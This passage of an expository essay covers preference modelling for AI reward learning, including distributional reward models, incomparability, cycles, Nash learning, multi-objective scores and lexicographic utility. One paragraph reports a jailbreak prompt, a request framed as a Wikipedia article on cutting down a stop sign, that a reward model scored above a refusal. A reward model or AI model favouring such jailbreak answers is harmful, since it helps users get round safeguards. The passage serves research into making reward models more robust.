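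P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μₐ − μᵦ) / √(σₐ² + σᵦ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The version in the table instead learns probabilities for ten fixed levels of utility.

A wide range of utilities for an answer suggests that something hidden affects how people judge it. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between the answers' means explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. The conflict between the criteria could therefore be detected without any labels for them.

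One jailbreak prompt was a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The article received a higher single score than a refusal. The distributional model also gave the article a higher mean, but with a wider range, so the refusal ranked higher when the researchers compared answers by the bottom 1% of their ranges.

The experiment shows that combining criteria can make a reward model favour harmful answers, but not how often this happens in practice. The relabelling created much of the conflict, and the researchers tested reward models rather than chatbots trained on them. Nobody had asked the raters which answer was better overall. Someone asked that about the stop sign might well have preferred the refusal. Part of the loss therefore comes from combining answers to two narrow questions as if they answered one broad question.

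Ranking by the low end suits a case where one criterion should act as a veto, but it is a poor rule for the pianist. Her lowest utilities are 0 for V, 1 for P and 2 for O, so a program given these exact values and ranking by the low end would send her to work, although O has the lowest average and is worse than P on 90% of occasions.

The formula also treats the utilities of two answers as independent, whereas a judge normally applies the same criterion to both. Suppose a visit with flowers is slightly better than one without, whichever criterion the judge applies. She'll choose the flowers every time, but if both visits' utilities have wide ranges, the formula predicts an almost even split.

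Several later methods collect more information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons don't determine the means and standard deviations, since doubling all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Doubling them also leaves the ranking by the bottom 1% unchanged, so this ambiguity doesn't undermine the jailbreak result. The paper adds two anchors, the probabilities that an answer's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If an answer's utility exceeds 0 on 84% of occasions and 1 on 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both 1.

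*AllotNet* learns several sets of weights and uses recorded facts about the context to determine how much each set counts. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each teacher. If the pianist knew what she had in mind each time she answered, she could do something similar by writing it down.

### When the judge has to answer

Suppose she chooses P over V exactly half the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that forced choices can't distinguish three explanations of an even split. She may find the two nearly equal and waver between them. She may have a firm preference each time, but one that depends on the criterion she applies. Or she may be unable to rank them and pick one because she has to.

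They assume that someone who can't rank two options is equally likely to pick either, and point out that other habits make the data even less informative. Suppose someone strictly prefers P on 20% of occasions and V on 40%, and can't rank them on the other 40%. If she always picks the option on the left when she can't rank them, and P is on the left, the program will record a 60% preference for P, even though she strictly prefers V twice as often as P.

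Asking the same question twice can help show how much of the disagreement between judges persists. In a model where each judge has a stable type, the persistent part is measured by the difference between how often two judges disagree and how often one judge reverses her own answer. The same calculation works for one judge on different days. If her answers on two days disagree half the time, but two answers on the same day disagree only a tenth of the time, most of the variation comes from something that lasts all day, such as a criterion. This assumes that she isn't remembering her earlier answer.

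Frequent reversals within a day could still mean either that the options are incomparable or that the person has a single utility function but can't detect small differences in utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) distinguish these two cases in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational, because she may choose differently the next time.

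The small-improvement argument suggests a way to tell these two people apart. First, the designer finds a small bonus and measures its value using a pair that she can rank. Suppose she prefers V to O 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in score. If a free train ticket raises V's share to 82%, the ticket is worth about 0.5. The designer then adds the ticket to V when she compares it with P. If P and V had equal scores, V now leads by 0.5, so she should choose it

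1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 62%

of the time. If she couldn't rank P and V, she probably still can't, and her choices should hardly move. With about 130 independent answers, the designer would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 62%.

The bonus test can't show whether two options are incomparable or the person's criterion is changing. Someone who firmly prefers P when she thinks of music and V when she thinks of her friend won't change either answer for a train ticket. The table therefore combines the bonus with two other tests.

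| Why she splits evenly between P and V | Asked again the same day | After a small bonus for V | Allowed to answer "I can't rank them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are nearly equal and she wavers | Often reverses | Chooses V about 62% of the time | Seldom does |
| Her criterion changes from day to day | Mostly repeats her answer | Hardly moves | Seldom does |
| She can't rank them | Often reverses | Hardly moves | Often does |

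Real answers would be less tidy than these predictions. Different kinds of activity may be harder to judge than the pair the designer used to value the ticket. A bonus worth 0.5 for that pair might then be worth only 0.2 here, and a person with complete preferences would seem not to respond. Someone who can't rank the activities, on the other hand, may use the ticket as an excuse to choose. The designer can learn more by trying several sizes of bonus. If judgements are noisy, V's share should rise steadily from the smallest bonus upwards, but if the activities are incomparable, it should stay flat until the bonus is large enough to decide the choice.

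Letting her not answer is simpler, but the option needs careful wording. Saravanan and colleagues prove that with a single button for "neither", we can learn how often she has no strict preference but not how often she means a tie. The experiments that let people report ties and "I don't know" separately avoided this problem.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose the pianist's answers form the cycle from the first section, where P beats V, V beats O and O beats P, because each winner is better on two of three criteria. From best to worst, the order is P, V, O for enjoyment, V, O, P for the good of others, and O, P, V for money.

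Fitting scores to these answers loses all the information in them. Each activity wins one comparison and loses the other, so all the activities have equal win totals and get equal scores. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although she gives the same answer every time.

Now suppose she applies just one of the three criteria on each occasion, chosen at random. She then prefers P to V two thirds of the time, because two of the three criteria favour P, and likewise V to O and O to P. The scores are equal again. But this time her preferences are never cyclic, since on each occasion she ranks all three activities in a consistent order. The cycle appears only when someone combines her answers from different occasions.

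Suppose someone usually prefers P to V, V to O and O to P. Changing criteria could explain this cycle only if the rates of the three preferences add up to no more than 200%, because any consistent ranking includes at most two of them. Rates of two-thirds each reach exactly that limit. Rates of 75% each add up to 225%, so their preferences must be circular on some occasions.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles to look for cycles in people's preferences. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble gave a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before, and the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He displayed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize, but between the first and the last by the chance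 of winning. Eight students compared every pair 20 times, and most of them showed this pattern. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also explains cycles as the result of different attributes deciding different comparisons.

The experiment can't show how common cycles are, because Tversky had selected the eight students from a larger group after a preliminary test. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne re-analysed his data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues repeated the experiment, and nearly all of their participants passed the test for changing rankings described above. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants also seldom violated transitivity, even when they had to choose. The case for cycles within one person at one time is therefore weak. Cycles in combined data are easier to explain,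 because they require only a change of criterion.

### Scoring pairs instead of options

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A single score can't represent this cycle, so the paper proposes a general preference model that predicts the result of each comparison directly.

A simple version gives each option i two coordinates, xᵢ and yᵢ, and uses

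s(i, j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

in place of the difference between two scores. Reversing the order of i and j changes only the sign, so the two probabilities still add up to 100%. If we place P, V and O at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, s is 0.87 for P against V, for V against O and for O against P. The logistic formula turns each of these into a probability of 70%.

Such a model predicts a cycle but doesn't determine which activity to choose. Munos and colleagues use game theory to decide. Suppose two players each propose an activity for Saturday, and a player's payoff is the probability that the pianist prefers his proposal to the other's. Each player follows a policy, which may choose at random among the activities. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they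 are in a Nash equilibrium.

To train a chatbot this way, Munos and colleagues first teach a preference model to compare two answers to a prompt. The chatbot then writes one answer, and an opponent, built from a blend of the chatbot's original and current versions, writes another. The chatbot's reward is the predicted probability that people prefer its answer. They tried the method on summarising text and used another language model as the judge, so the results provide little evidence about how people's own preferences are structured. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

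In the example with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, V beats each of the others 60% of the time, so the Nash policy always chooses V. This avoids the Borda count's mistake, but the policy still depends only on her choices, which don't show how strong her preferences are. It would still always choose V if V were only slightly better than P on 60% of occasions and far worse on the rest.

In a cycle, a small change in how often she uses each criterion can change which activity has the highest score, but it hardly changes the Nash policy. Suppose she judges by enjoyment on 34% of occasions and by each of the other two criteria on 33%. P then scores slightly higher than V and O, and a program that maximises the score will send her to the piano every Saturday. If the extra percentage point moves from enjoyment to the good of others, V scores highest and the program will send her to her friend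 every Saturday. The Nash policy chooses P, V and O with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34% in the first case, and 34%, 34% and 32% in the second.

Munos and colleagues think that such a mixture better reflects the diversity of human preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly argues that a policy which always makes the same choice can't capture a lack of consensus. The argument is persuasive when the criteria belong to different people, who each get their way some of the time, but weaker when they all belong to one person. If the pianist is thinking about her friend this morning, a lottery that sends her to work a third of the time doesn't serve her well, and the program would do better to ask what matters to her today.

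Pairwise models also don't represent incomparability. Someone who can't rank P and V violates completeness, though her preferences may be transitive. This differs from a cycle, which violates transitivity but still includes a preference between every two options. Pairwise models don't require transitivity, but they keep completeness by assuming that the probabilities of preferring P to V and V to P add up to 100%, which excludes the answer that neither is better.

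A pairwise model can still record how incomparability affects forced choices. Suppose she splits evenly between P and V, and evenly between P and V with a free train ticket, but nearly always prefers V with the ticket to V without it. As in the small-improvement argument, no single score fits this pattern, but a pairwise model does. The Nash policy is also sensible here, since it may choose P, V with the ticket or any mixture of the two, but never V without the ticket. However, the model gives a probability of 50% for P over V, as it would for two identical cups of coffee, so the program can't tell from that figure alone whether she is indifferent or unable to decide.

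A model needs separate answers for "equally good" and "can't compare" to distinguish between them. Drago and colleagues include both. Their model makes "can't compare" more likely the more the objectives disagree about which option is better, and it needs a separate score for each objective to measure that disagreement.

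## Do several scores serve better than one?

Two scores can record that the pianist is unable to rank practice against a visit, which a single score can't. If one score is higher for practice and the other is higher for the visit, a program can treat the disagreement as a sign that she has no preference either way. Economists worked out the theory of such preferences long before language models existed.

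### Preference as agreement

Drago and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern questioned the completeness axiom. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it. He kept a single function, which always gives a preferred lottery a higher expected utility. But a higher expected utility doesn't always indicate a preference, as with the numbers for the law and philosophy careers. In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem by using a set of functions. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

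Suppose that two functions describe the pianist's preferences.

| | P | V | V with a free train ticket | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function that stresses music | 10 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Function that stresses friendship | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Both functions score practice and the visit above overtime, so she prefers either to overtime. The functions rank practice and the visit in opposite orders, so she can't rank those two. The ticket raises the visit's score under both functions, but the order of the improved visit and practice still depends on the function, so she still can't rank them, as in the small-improvement argument.

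The theorem keeps transitivity and independence, assumes that every lottery is at least as good as itself, and drops completeness. It also replaces the first section's version of continuity, which the pianist violates. She ranks V below V with a ticket and above O, so that version requires some gamble between those two to be exactly as good as V. A gamble that yields V with a ticket with probability α, and O otherwise, matches V under the first function when 7α = 6 (α ≈ 0.86) and under the second when 11α = 10 (α ≈ 0.91). Between these probabilities she can't rank the gamble against V, and no value of α makes them equally good.

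Dubra and his colleagues instead require preferences to hold in the limit. If lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p, lotteries q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and each pₙ is at least as good as qₙ, then p must be at least as good as q. These conditions are enough if there are finitely many outcomes. If there are infinitely many, the outcomes must also form a compact space, which means that every infinite sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to one of the outcomes. The utility functions are then continuous.

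More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. We could add the average of the pianist's two functions without changing any preference, because an option that scores higher on both functions also scores higher on their average. So the theorem doesn't imply that she has two selves, one musical and one friendly. If hard choices arise because "better" is vague, each function is one acceptable way of making the word precise.

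Each function should be a reasonable overall judgement rather than a score for a single objective, such as music or friendship. If each function scored only one objective, she would prefer one option to another only if it Pareto-dominated the other, and this would leave too many options unranked. In the earlier example where her friend has a high fever and no medicine, replaying a familiar scale might score 0.1 for music and 0 for friendship, and fetching the medicine might score 0 and 10. Neither option dominates, although fetching the medicine is obviously better. Two weighted sums would both rank fetching the medicine higher. With weights of 0.9 for music and 0.1 for friendship, it wins by 1 to 0.09, and with the weights reversed, it wins by 9 to 0.01.

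### Choosing from a Pareto front

Suppose the pianist lives near her friend, and a program finds four plans for her Saturday. Their scores for music and friendship are (9, 2) for mostly practising, (6, 6) for dividing the day, (2, 9) for mostly visiting, and (5, 5) for dividing the day but missing a train. The second plan dominates the last because it scores higher on both. No plan dominates any of the other three, so those three form the Pareto front. If she cares only about these two scores, she has no reason to choose a plan outside the front, but the front doesn't determine which of the three she should choose.

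A designer can fix the weights and train one agent to maximise the weighted sum. This is simple, but anyone who wants a different balance has to train another agent. Alternatively, the designer can train several agents with different weights, or one agent that takes the weights as an input, and let someone choose the balance later. Even with many weights, weighted sums miss balanced plans in a concave part of the Pareto front.

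Researchers often grade a set of plans by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area containing every pair of scores that at least one plan matches or beats. Measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume of the three plans is 2 × 9 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 48, while that of the divided day alone is 36. Because adding plans can raise the hypervolume, this measure favours methods that offer more options, even if the pianist only ever wants the divided day.

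### Learning from "I can't compare them"

Drago and colleagues learn a vector of scores by asking people to compare two courses of behaviour. A person can prefer the first, prefer the second, call them equally good or say that she can't compare them. She doesn't have to state any weights or judge each objective separately.

Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be the first option's lead over the second on each objective, with a negative number where it is behind. Let m be the average lead. The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a strength:

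- Prefer the first: (δ₁ + δ₂ + …) / 2
- Prefer the second: −(δ₁ + δ₂ + …) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Can't compare: γ√((δ₁ − m)² + (δ₂ − m)² + …) + β

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its strength, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four strengths. The numbers α and β reflect how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and γ reflects how strongly conflict between the objectives affects her. With one objective and only the first two answers, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

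The table gives the model's predictions for music and friendship when α = 1, β = 0 and γ is about 0.57.

| First option's lead (music, friendship) | Prefer first | Prefer second | Equally good | Can't compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (3, 3) | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| (6, 0) | 59% | 0% | 8% | 33% |
| (5, −5) | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |

The model handles the medicine case better than Pareto dominance does. It gives a 70% chance that she prefers fetching the medicine and a 28% chance that she can't compare the options. At these settings, she is more likely to prefer the first option than to say she can't compare them if and only if both 0.9δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ and 0.1δ₁ + 0.9δ₂ are positive. These are the two weighted sums that ranked the medicine above the scale. The model is therefore a noisy version of requiring two utility functions to agree. Raising γ moves the functions'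 weights further apart until, when γ is about 0.71, each function gives weight to only one objective. As γ approaches 0, both functions approach an equally weighted sum.

In the third row of the table, an option that is better for music and no worse for friendship still has a 33% chance of the answer "can't compare", because the formula measures how much the leads differ in size even when no objective favours the other option. With two or three objectives, a suitable γ at least makes a preference for a dominant option more likely than "can't compare", but with four or more, no γ guarantees this while meeting the model's other requirements.

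Some psychological evidence supports linking this answer to conflict. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. But people also say they can't compare options when they find the question unclear, as some respondents may have done in the Dutch survey of incomes and health. The model's β accounts for this tendency if it is the same for every pair. If confusion is more common for some pairs than for others, the model will wrongly count it as conflict between objectives.

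### Why the scores are hard to fit

The loss for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the difference between two scores, so a program that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that no sensible model with four answers has a convex loss when there are two or more objectives.

Suppose the pianist says she can't compare P and V. This fits P being 5 points better for music and 5 points worse for friendship, and it fits the reverse equally well. In the example above, the penalty for her answer is 0.08 at either (5, −5) or (−5, 5). Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the penalty rises to 1.74 because the model predicts that she would call identical options equally good. The penalty function is therefore not bowl-shaped (convex).

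The proof covers every model that meets a few natural requirements. "Equally good" must be the most likely answer when all the leads are 0, and "can't compare" must be the most likely when one option is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the others. On the line from (−x, x) through (0, 0) to (x, −x), "can't compare" has a probability above a quarter at both ends when x is large, so its penalty stays below a fixed limit as x grows. A convex curve that stays below a fixed limit in both directions must be flat, so the probability of "can't compare" must be constant along the line. By the same reasoning, the probability of each preference must be constant and the probability of "equally good" must be 0 everywhere on the line. This contradicts the requirement that "equally good" is the most likely answer in the middle.

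A program may therefore settle on scores that fit worse than the best available ones. Drago and colleagues prove a guarantee for such scores, but it includes an error term that grows with the share of "can't compare" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving many convex problems, but nobody has yet found an efficient procedure for three.

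### How many objectives are there?

Drago and colleagues assume that the designer knows the number of objectives. Finding the smallest number that explains a person's preferences would be more convenient, but this is computationally hard even if her answers contain no errors.

Suppose the pianist prefers one day to another only if it includes everything the other includes and something more. Her possible days contain one or two of three activities: practice, visiting and overtime. She prefers a day of practice and visiting to a day of practice alone, but can't rank practice alone against a day of visiting and overtime. A set of rankings can represent this only if at least one puts practice alone above visiting and overtime, and at least one puts visiting alone above practice and overtime. No single ranking can do both, because visiting and overtime must rank above visiting alone, and practice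 and overtime above practice alone, so practice alone would have to rank above itself. For the same reason, a ranking that puts overtime alone above practice and visiting can't do either of the other two jobs, so she needs three rankings.

Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings needed the order dimension. For each unranked pair, one ranking must favour the first option and another must favour the second. With only two rankings, the order of such a pair in one forces the opposite order in the other. With three, one ranking's order no longer settles the others, and the number of combinations to check can grow very large. Deciding whether three rankings are enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of options, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

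A designer can try two scores, then three, and see which version better predicts answers the program wasn't trained on. But accurate predictions don't guarantee that the scores correspond to music, friendship or anything else she would recognise.

### What the answers can recover

The formula depends only on the sum of the leads and how spread out they are. Suppose one option leads another by (3, 0, 0) on three objectives. Leads of (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and spread, so the model predicts the same answers, even though the first option no longer dominates because it is worse on the third objective. We could change all the options' scores in a corresponding way without affecting any prediction, so we couldn't identify the correct scores even with unlimited answers.

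Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, sufficiently varied comparisons determine much more. The comparisons still don't determine which score belongs to which objective, or how large the conflict between the objectives is compared with their total. If the person's answers follow the model and the fit is perfect, any policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned scores also maximises some weighted sum of the true ones, provided that the designer hasn't set γ too low. With three objectives, the policy is guaranteed to be on the true Pareto front only if the weights are nearly equal. Otherwise, it may fall slightly short of the front.

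The objectives can always be added into a single number. Like Aumann's function, this sum is higher for the preferred option when one option is better on every objective. But it also ranks options that the person can't compare, so a program that maximises it would ignore the information that the fourth answer provided.

These results apply to people whose answers follow the formula. Drago and colleagues illustrate the results in a small simulated grid world, so we don't yet know how well the model describes real judgements.

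### Choosing after training

LEMUR, a system by Adikari and colleagues, avoids the problem of unidentifiable objectives by learning a separate reward model for each teacher. It trains six policies on different weighted sums of the teachers' learned rewards. Each person affected can then choose the policy that serves her best.

They tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks, mostly with two computer-generated teachers. In two of the tasks, one teacher preferred a robot to move fast and the other preferred it to move slowly and save energy. They compared LEMUR with an agent whose single reward model learned from both teachers' answers together, and with an agent that maximised the average of two separately learned rewards. Neither agent made much progress on any task, while LEMUR came closest to the results of a system that knew the true rewards.

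This comparison favours LEMUR in two ways. For each teacher, the researchers counted the best result from any of the six policies, so one policy could please the first teacher and another the second, while each single-reward agent had to please both with one policy. LEMUR's policies also learned from one another's experience, and removing this sharing reduced performance more than removing any other component they tested. The agent that maximised the average reward had the same goal as a LEMUR policy with equal weights, so combining two rewards into one number can't alone explain its failure.

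Like LEMUR, another method learned a vector of rewards and trained six policies, but it pooled the teachers' answers. LEMUR had a clearly larger hypervolume than this method on only one of four tasks, a hopping robot (3.67 million against 2.27 million). On the other three, the difference was within one standard deviation.

In the main tests, the researchers gave LEMUR each teacher's weights on the underlying rewards besides the comparisons, and asked the teachers to judge pairs under slightly different weights. Drago and colleagues object to an earlier method of this kind because it would require a person to put numbers on the objectives before answering. Adikari and colleagues report that LEMUR still found good compromises without the weights. In a small trial, the researchers themselves acted as teachers, and 200 comparisons from each were enough to produce recognisably different ways of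 running.

### Setting the weights in the prompt

Storing a separate chatbot for every balance of objectives a user might want would be expensive. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a single language model trained to read each objective's weight at the start of the prompt. A user could ask for 70% humour and 30% helpfulness, then change the weights for the next question. The method requires a separate reward model for each objective, but no further human comparisons.

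They compared their model with five versions of a language model, each trained on a single reward with fixed weights. Their model had a hypervolume of 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, against 6.8 for the five fixed versions together. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.0. Part of the gain may come from testing their model at eleven settings and the baseline at only five. Reward models rather than people scored the answers.

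He and colleagues also measured whether raising an objective's weight reliably shifted the answers towards that objective. They claim that their model significantly outperformed all the others, but it tied with the fixed versions, which also put every setting in the right order. Its main advantages over those versions are therefore convenience and a wider range of good answers. The model also worked with new weights, although these all lay between the extremes used in training.

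The training method treats the weights partly as targets. It penalises the model if its average scores are too far from the weights, so a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness is also a target score of 0.3. But a user who cares more about humour than helpfulness doesn't necessarily want her answers to be less helpful than they could be. The zero point and unit of a learned score are also arbitrary, so the same target could be hard to reach with one reward model and easy with another.

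### Fixing weights or minimums before training

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a chatbot on several objectives, using weights the user sets before training. People, or a simple rule, compare answers separately on each objective, and the program trains the chatbot directly on these comparisons without fitting a reward model. For each objective, it calculates which small change to the chatbot would reduce that objective's loss fastest. If these changes conflict, it looks for a compromise close to their weighted sum that also helps the objective that would otherwise do worst. It limits this correction so that an objective with a small weight doesn't gain too much influence.

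They tested the method on summaries of online posts, with people judging quality and the shorter summary counted as more concise. These two objectives favoured opposite summaries in 60% of about 93,000 pairs. When one objective had a much larger weight, two methods based on weighted losses usually improved that objective at the expense of the other, while the new method improved both. In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness with equal weights, a language model judge preferred the new method's answers in 47% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the chatbot and the rival method. The rivals also used separate comparisons and weights, so these figures don't measure the gain over a single learned reward.

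Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, their training can settle only at a point where no small change would reduce the weighted loss at a positive rate. Ordinary training on a weighted loss is designed to reach the same kind of point. The user's weights define the goal for both methods, but the loss can have many such points, so a better training path may still lead to a better chatbot.

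A designer who finds weights hard to choose can instead pick one main objective and set a minimum for each of the others. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, presents an algorithm called MOPO that maximises the main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. In the earlier example, no non-negative weights selected the divided day, but a minimum for friendship can, as long as the pianist can't toss a coin between plans. Agnihotri reports that the method works for language models with billions of parameters. Setting the thresholds still involves a trade-off, because raising the minimum for friendship may leave the pianist with less music.

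### Does a vector only postpone the single number?

A sceptic could say that all these methods still end up with a single number. Each LEMUR policy maximises a weighted sum, the prompts of He and colleagues contain weights, and Chen and colleagues ask for weights at the start. An agent can do only one thing at a time, so somebody has to decide how much music to give up for friendship. Sutton's remark that there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem seems to apply here.

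The sceptic is right that somebody has to choose, but choosing requires less information than calculating a single score. If the pianist picks the divided day at (6, 6) over (9, 2) and (2, 9), her choice fits any weight on friendship from three quarters to four thirds of the weight on music. She doesn't need to know where in that range her weight lies, or whether she has a precise weight at all. She may also pick the divided day because she has to pick something, without accepting any rate of exchange between music and friendship for next Saturday.

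Keeping the scores separate also lets her see what she would give up. If she divides the day instead of mostly practising, her music score falls by 3 points and her friendship score rises by 4. If the program had added the scores, she would see only the totals, 11 for mostly practising and 12 for dividing the day. She might then accept the recommendation without realising that it reduces her musical progress by a third.

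If her priorities change, she can choose another plan from the front or put new weights in the prompt, an advantage that Vamplew and his colleagues stressed. This depends on training over a wide enough range of weights. Steps of 0.1 give 11 possible settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. A model that accepts weights it was not trained on needs less training, but somebody still has to check that it behaves well at every setting.

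Separate scores also allow a program to stop and ask. If the two functions in the first table rank P and V differently, the program can tell the pianist that it has no grounds for recommending either. A program with one score recommends whichever option scores higher, even if the difference comes from an arbitrary choice of weights. When there is time to ask, it is better to let her decide than to settle the matter in advance with a number she never saw. If her friend is already waiting at the station, delaying is also a choice, and a later section discusses what an agent should do then.

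Using several scores doesn't resolve the trade-offs inside each one. Someone who judges helpfulness may be combining accuracy, clarity and tone, and a reward model for helpfulness will hide that compromise just as a single overall reward would. In LEMUR, each teacher's reward can be a weighted sum of several others. A designer can keep splitting the scores, but this makes the front harder to search and the choice harder for the user.

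Letting users choose may also give them control over something that isn't theirs to decide. He and colleagues trained their model with harmlessness weights from 0 to 1, so a user could set the weight to 0. That setting may suit a researcher testing the model, but a developer would have good reason to withhold it from the public. The developer could set a minimum for harmlessness and let users adjust the other objectives only as long as that minimum is met.

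## Does a strict order of priorities serve better?

A developer who requires a minimum of harmlessness before users can adjust anything else gives one objective special status. A strict order of priorities goes further. It ranks options by the most important objective, uses the second only to break ties, uses the third only to break any ties that remain, and so on. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries arrange words the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow.

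Suppose the pianist gives friendship strict priority over music, so that music matters only when two days are equally good for friendship. She then prefers a Saturday that scores 7 for friendship and 0 for music to one that scores 6.9 for friendship and 10 for music. This is a lexicographic order. It ranks every pair of options, unlike the previous section's sets of utility functions, which left some pairs unranked.

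### Higher goods

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, collects cases in which people have claimed that one good outranks another in this way. On the standard reading, which some scholars dispute, John Stuart Mill thought that intellectual pleasures are always better than merely sensory ones, whatever the quantities. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Cardinal Newman thought that a single minor sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, discusses a more everyday principle, that it would be wrong to kill an innocent person to spare others a mild headache, however many people would have one.

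Some of these examples support only something weaker than a full lexicographic order. Someone may feel that no number of hot baths would make up for a life without poetry, and still skip a poem to have a bath. If poetry had strict priority, the slightest gain in poetry would outweigh every bath they could ever take. The refusals to trade described earlier also seem lexicographic, but few people kept to them strictly.

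### Why no utility function fits

As mentioned in the first section, no utility function represents a ranking that puts hours at the piano first and uses time with the friend only to break ties. To prove this, suppose the pianist can practise for any length of time from 0 to 8 hours and then either visit her friend or not. Suppose also that some utility function u represents her ranking.

Take any length of practice x. She prefers to add a visit, so u(x, visit) is greater than u(x, no visit). Between any two different numbers there is a fraction, so we can pick one that lies between these two. Now take a longer practice z. Even without a visit, z beats x with a visit, so

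u(x, no visit) < u(x, visit) < u(z, no visit) < u(z, visit).

The interval for z therefore lies entirely above the interval for x, so the fractions we picked from them must differ. The same is true of any two different lengths of practice, so we have a different fraction for every number from 0 to 8.

There aren't enough fractions for this. We can list all the positive fractions (1/1, 1/2, 2/1, 1/3, 3/1 and so on) and insert zero and the negative ones, but no list contains every number from 0 to 8. Given any list of such numbers written as decimals, we can construct a new one that differs from the first number in the first decimal place, from the second number in the second place, and so on. If we use only the digits 4 and 5, the new number has just one decimal form, so it can't be on the list. The utility function therefore can't exist, even if it's allowed to be discontinuous.

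The proof works only if practice time varies continuously. If the pianist counts only whole minutes, a utility of 2 for each minute of practice and 1 for a visit ranks all her days correctly. Smith describes a similar method for headaches. If one headache has a utility of −1, two have a total of −1½, three −1¾ and so on, the total never reaches −2, so we can give a death a utility of −2 and rank it as worse than any number of headaches. The drawback is that each additional person's headache counts for less than the previous person's.

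Numbers that rank certain outcomes correctly may still rank gambles wrongly. Suppose the pianist compares gambles by average practice first, so she prefers a 40% chance of an extra minute at the piano to a certain visit. But that chance adds only 0.8 to her expected utility, while the visit adds 1.

### Utility as a list of numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had considered the possibility of a lexicographic decision theory, and in 1954 Melvin Hausner worked it out. He kept completeness, transitivity and independence but dropped continuity, the axiom that matches every option in between with some gamble on a better and a worse one. If there are finitely many outcomes, his theorem says that preferences over lotteries satisfy the three remaining axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a list of numbers such that:

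- the list for a lottery is the average of its outcomes' lists, entry by entry, weighted by their probabilities;
- one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its list is at least as high in lexicographic order.

If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, and the result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The new theorem is restrictive because it implies that anyone who can compare every pair of lotteries and accepts transitivity and independence, but whose preferences don't fit a single expected utility, must have a strict order of priorities.

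Different lists can represent the same preferences. We can change the unit and zero point of each entry, and we can add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For example, adding 100 times the first entry to the second changes no preference, because the second entry counts only when two options have equal first entries, and then both second entries change by the same amount. Adding even a small multiple of the second entry to the first would change some preferences.

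A single infinite number can't replace a list. Smith imagines a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a minute chance. If death has a utility of minus infinity, all three drugs have that expected utility, and the theory permits the doctor to choose any of them. If death instead scores (−1, 0) on a list, the drugs' first entries are −0.2, −0.01 and almost 0, so the third drug is best. Lists can also rank two deaths, at (−2, 0), below one.

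### Safety first

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many entries a list needs, but Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition under which two are enough. They assume there is one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. They call this axiom Safety First. Continuity can't hold for such an outcome, so they assume it only for lotteries among the other, safe outcomes. They keep the other three axioms for all lotteries.

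Suppose the pianist's friend is now dangerously ill and might die if left alone. Plan A is to spend most of Saturday at his bedside, and plan B is to spend most of it practising and telephone him often. He survives with probability 0.99 under A and 0.98 under B. Counting her reward as 0 if he dies, she gets an average of 10 under A and 60 under B.

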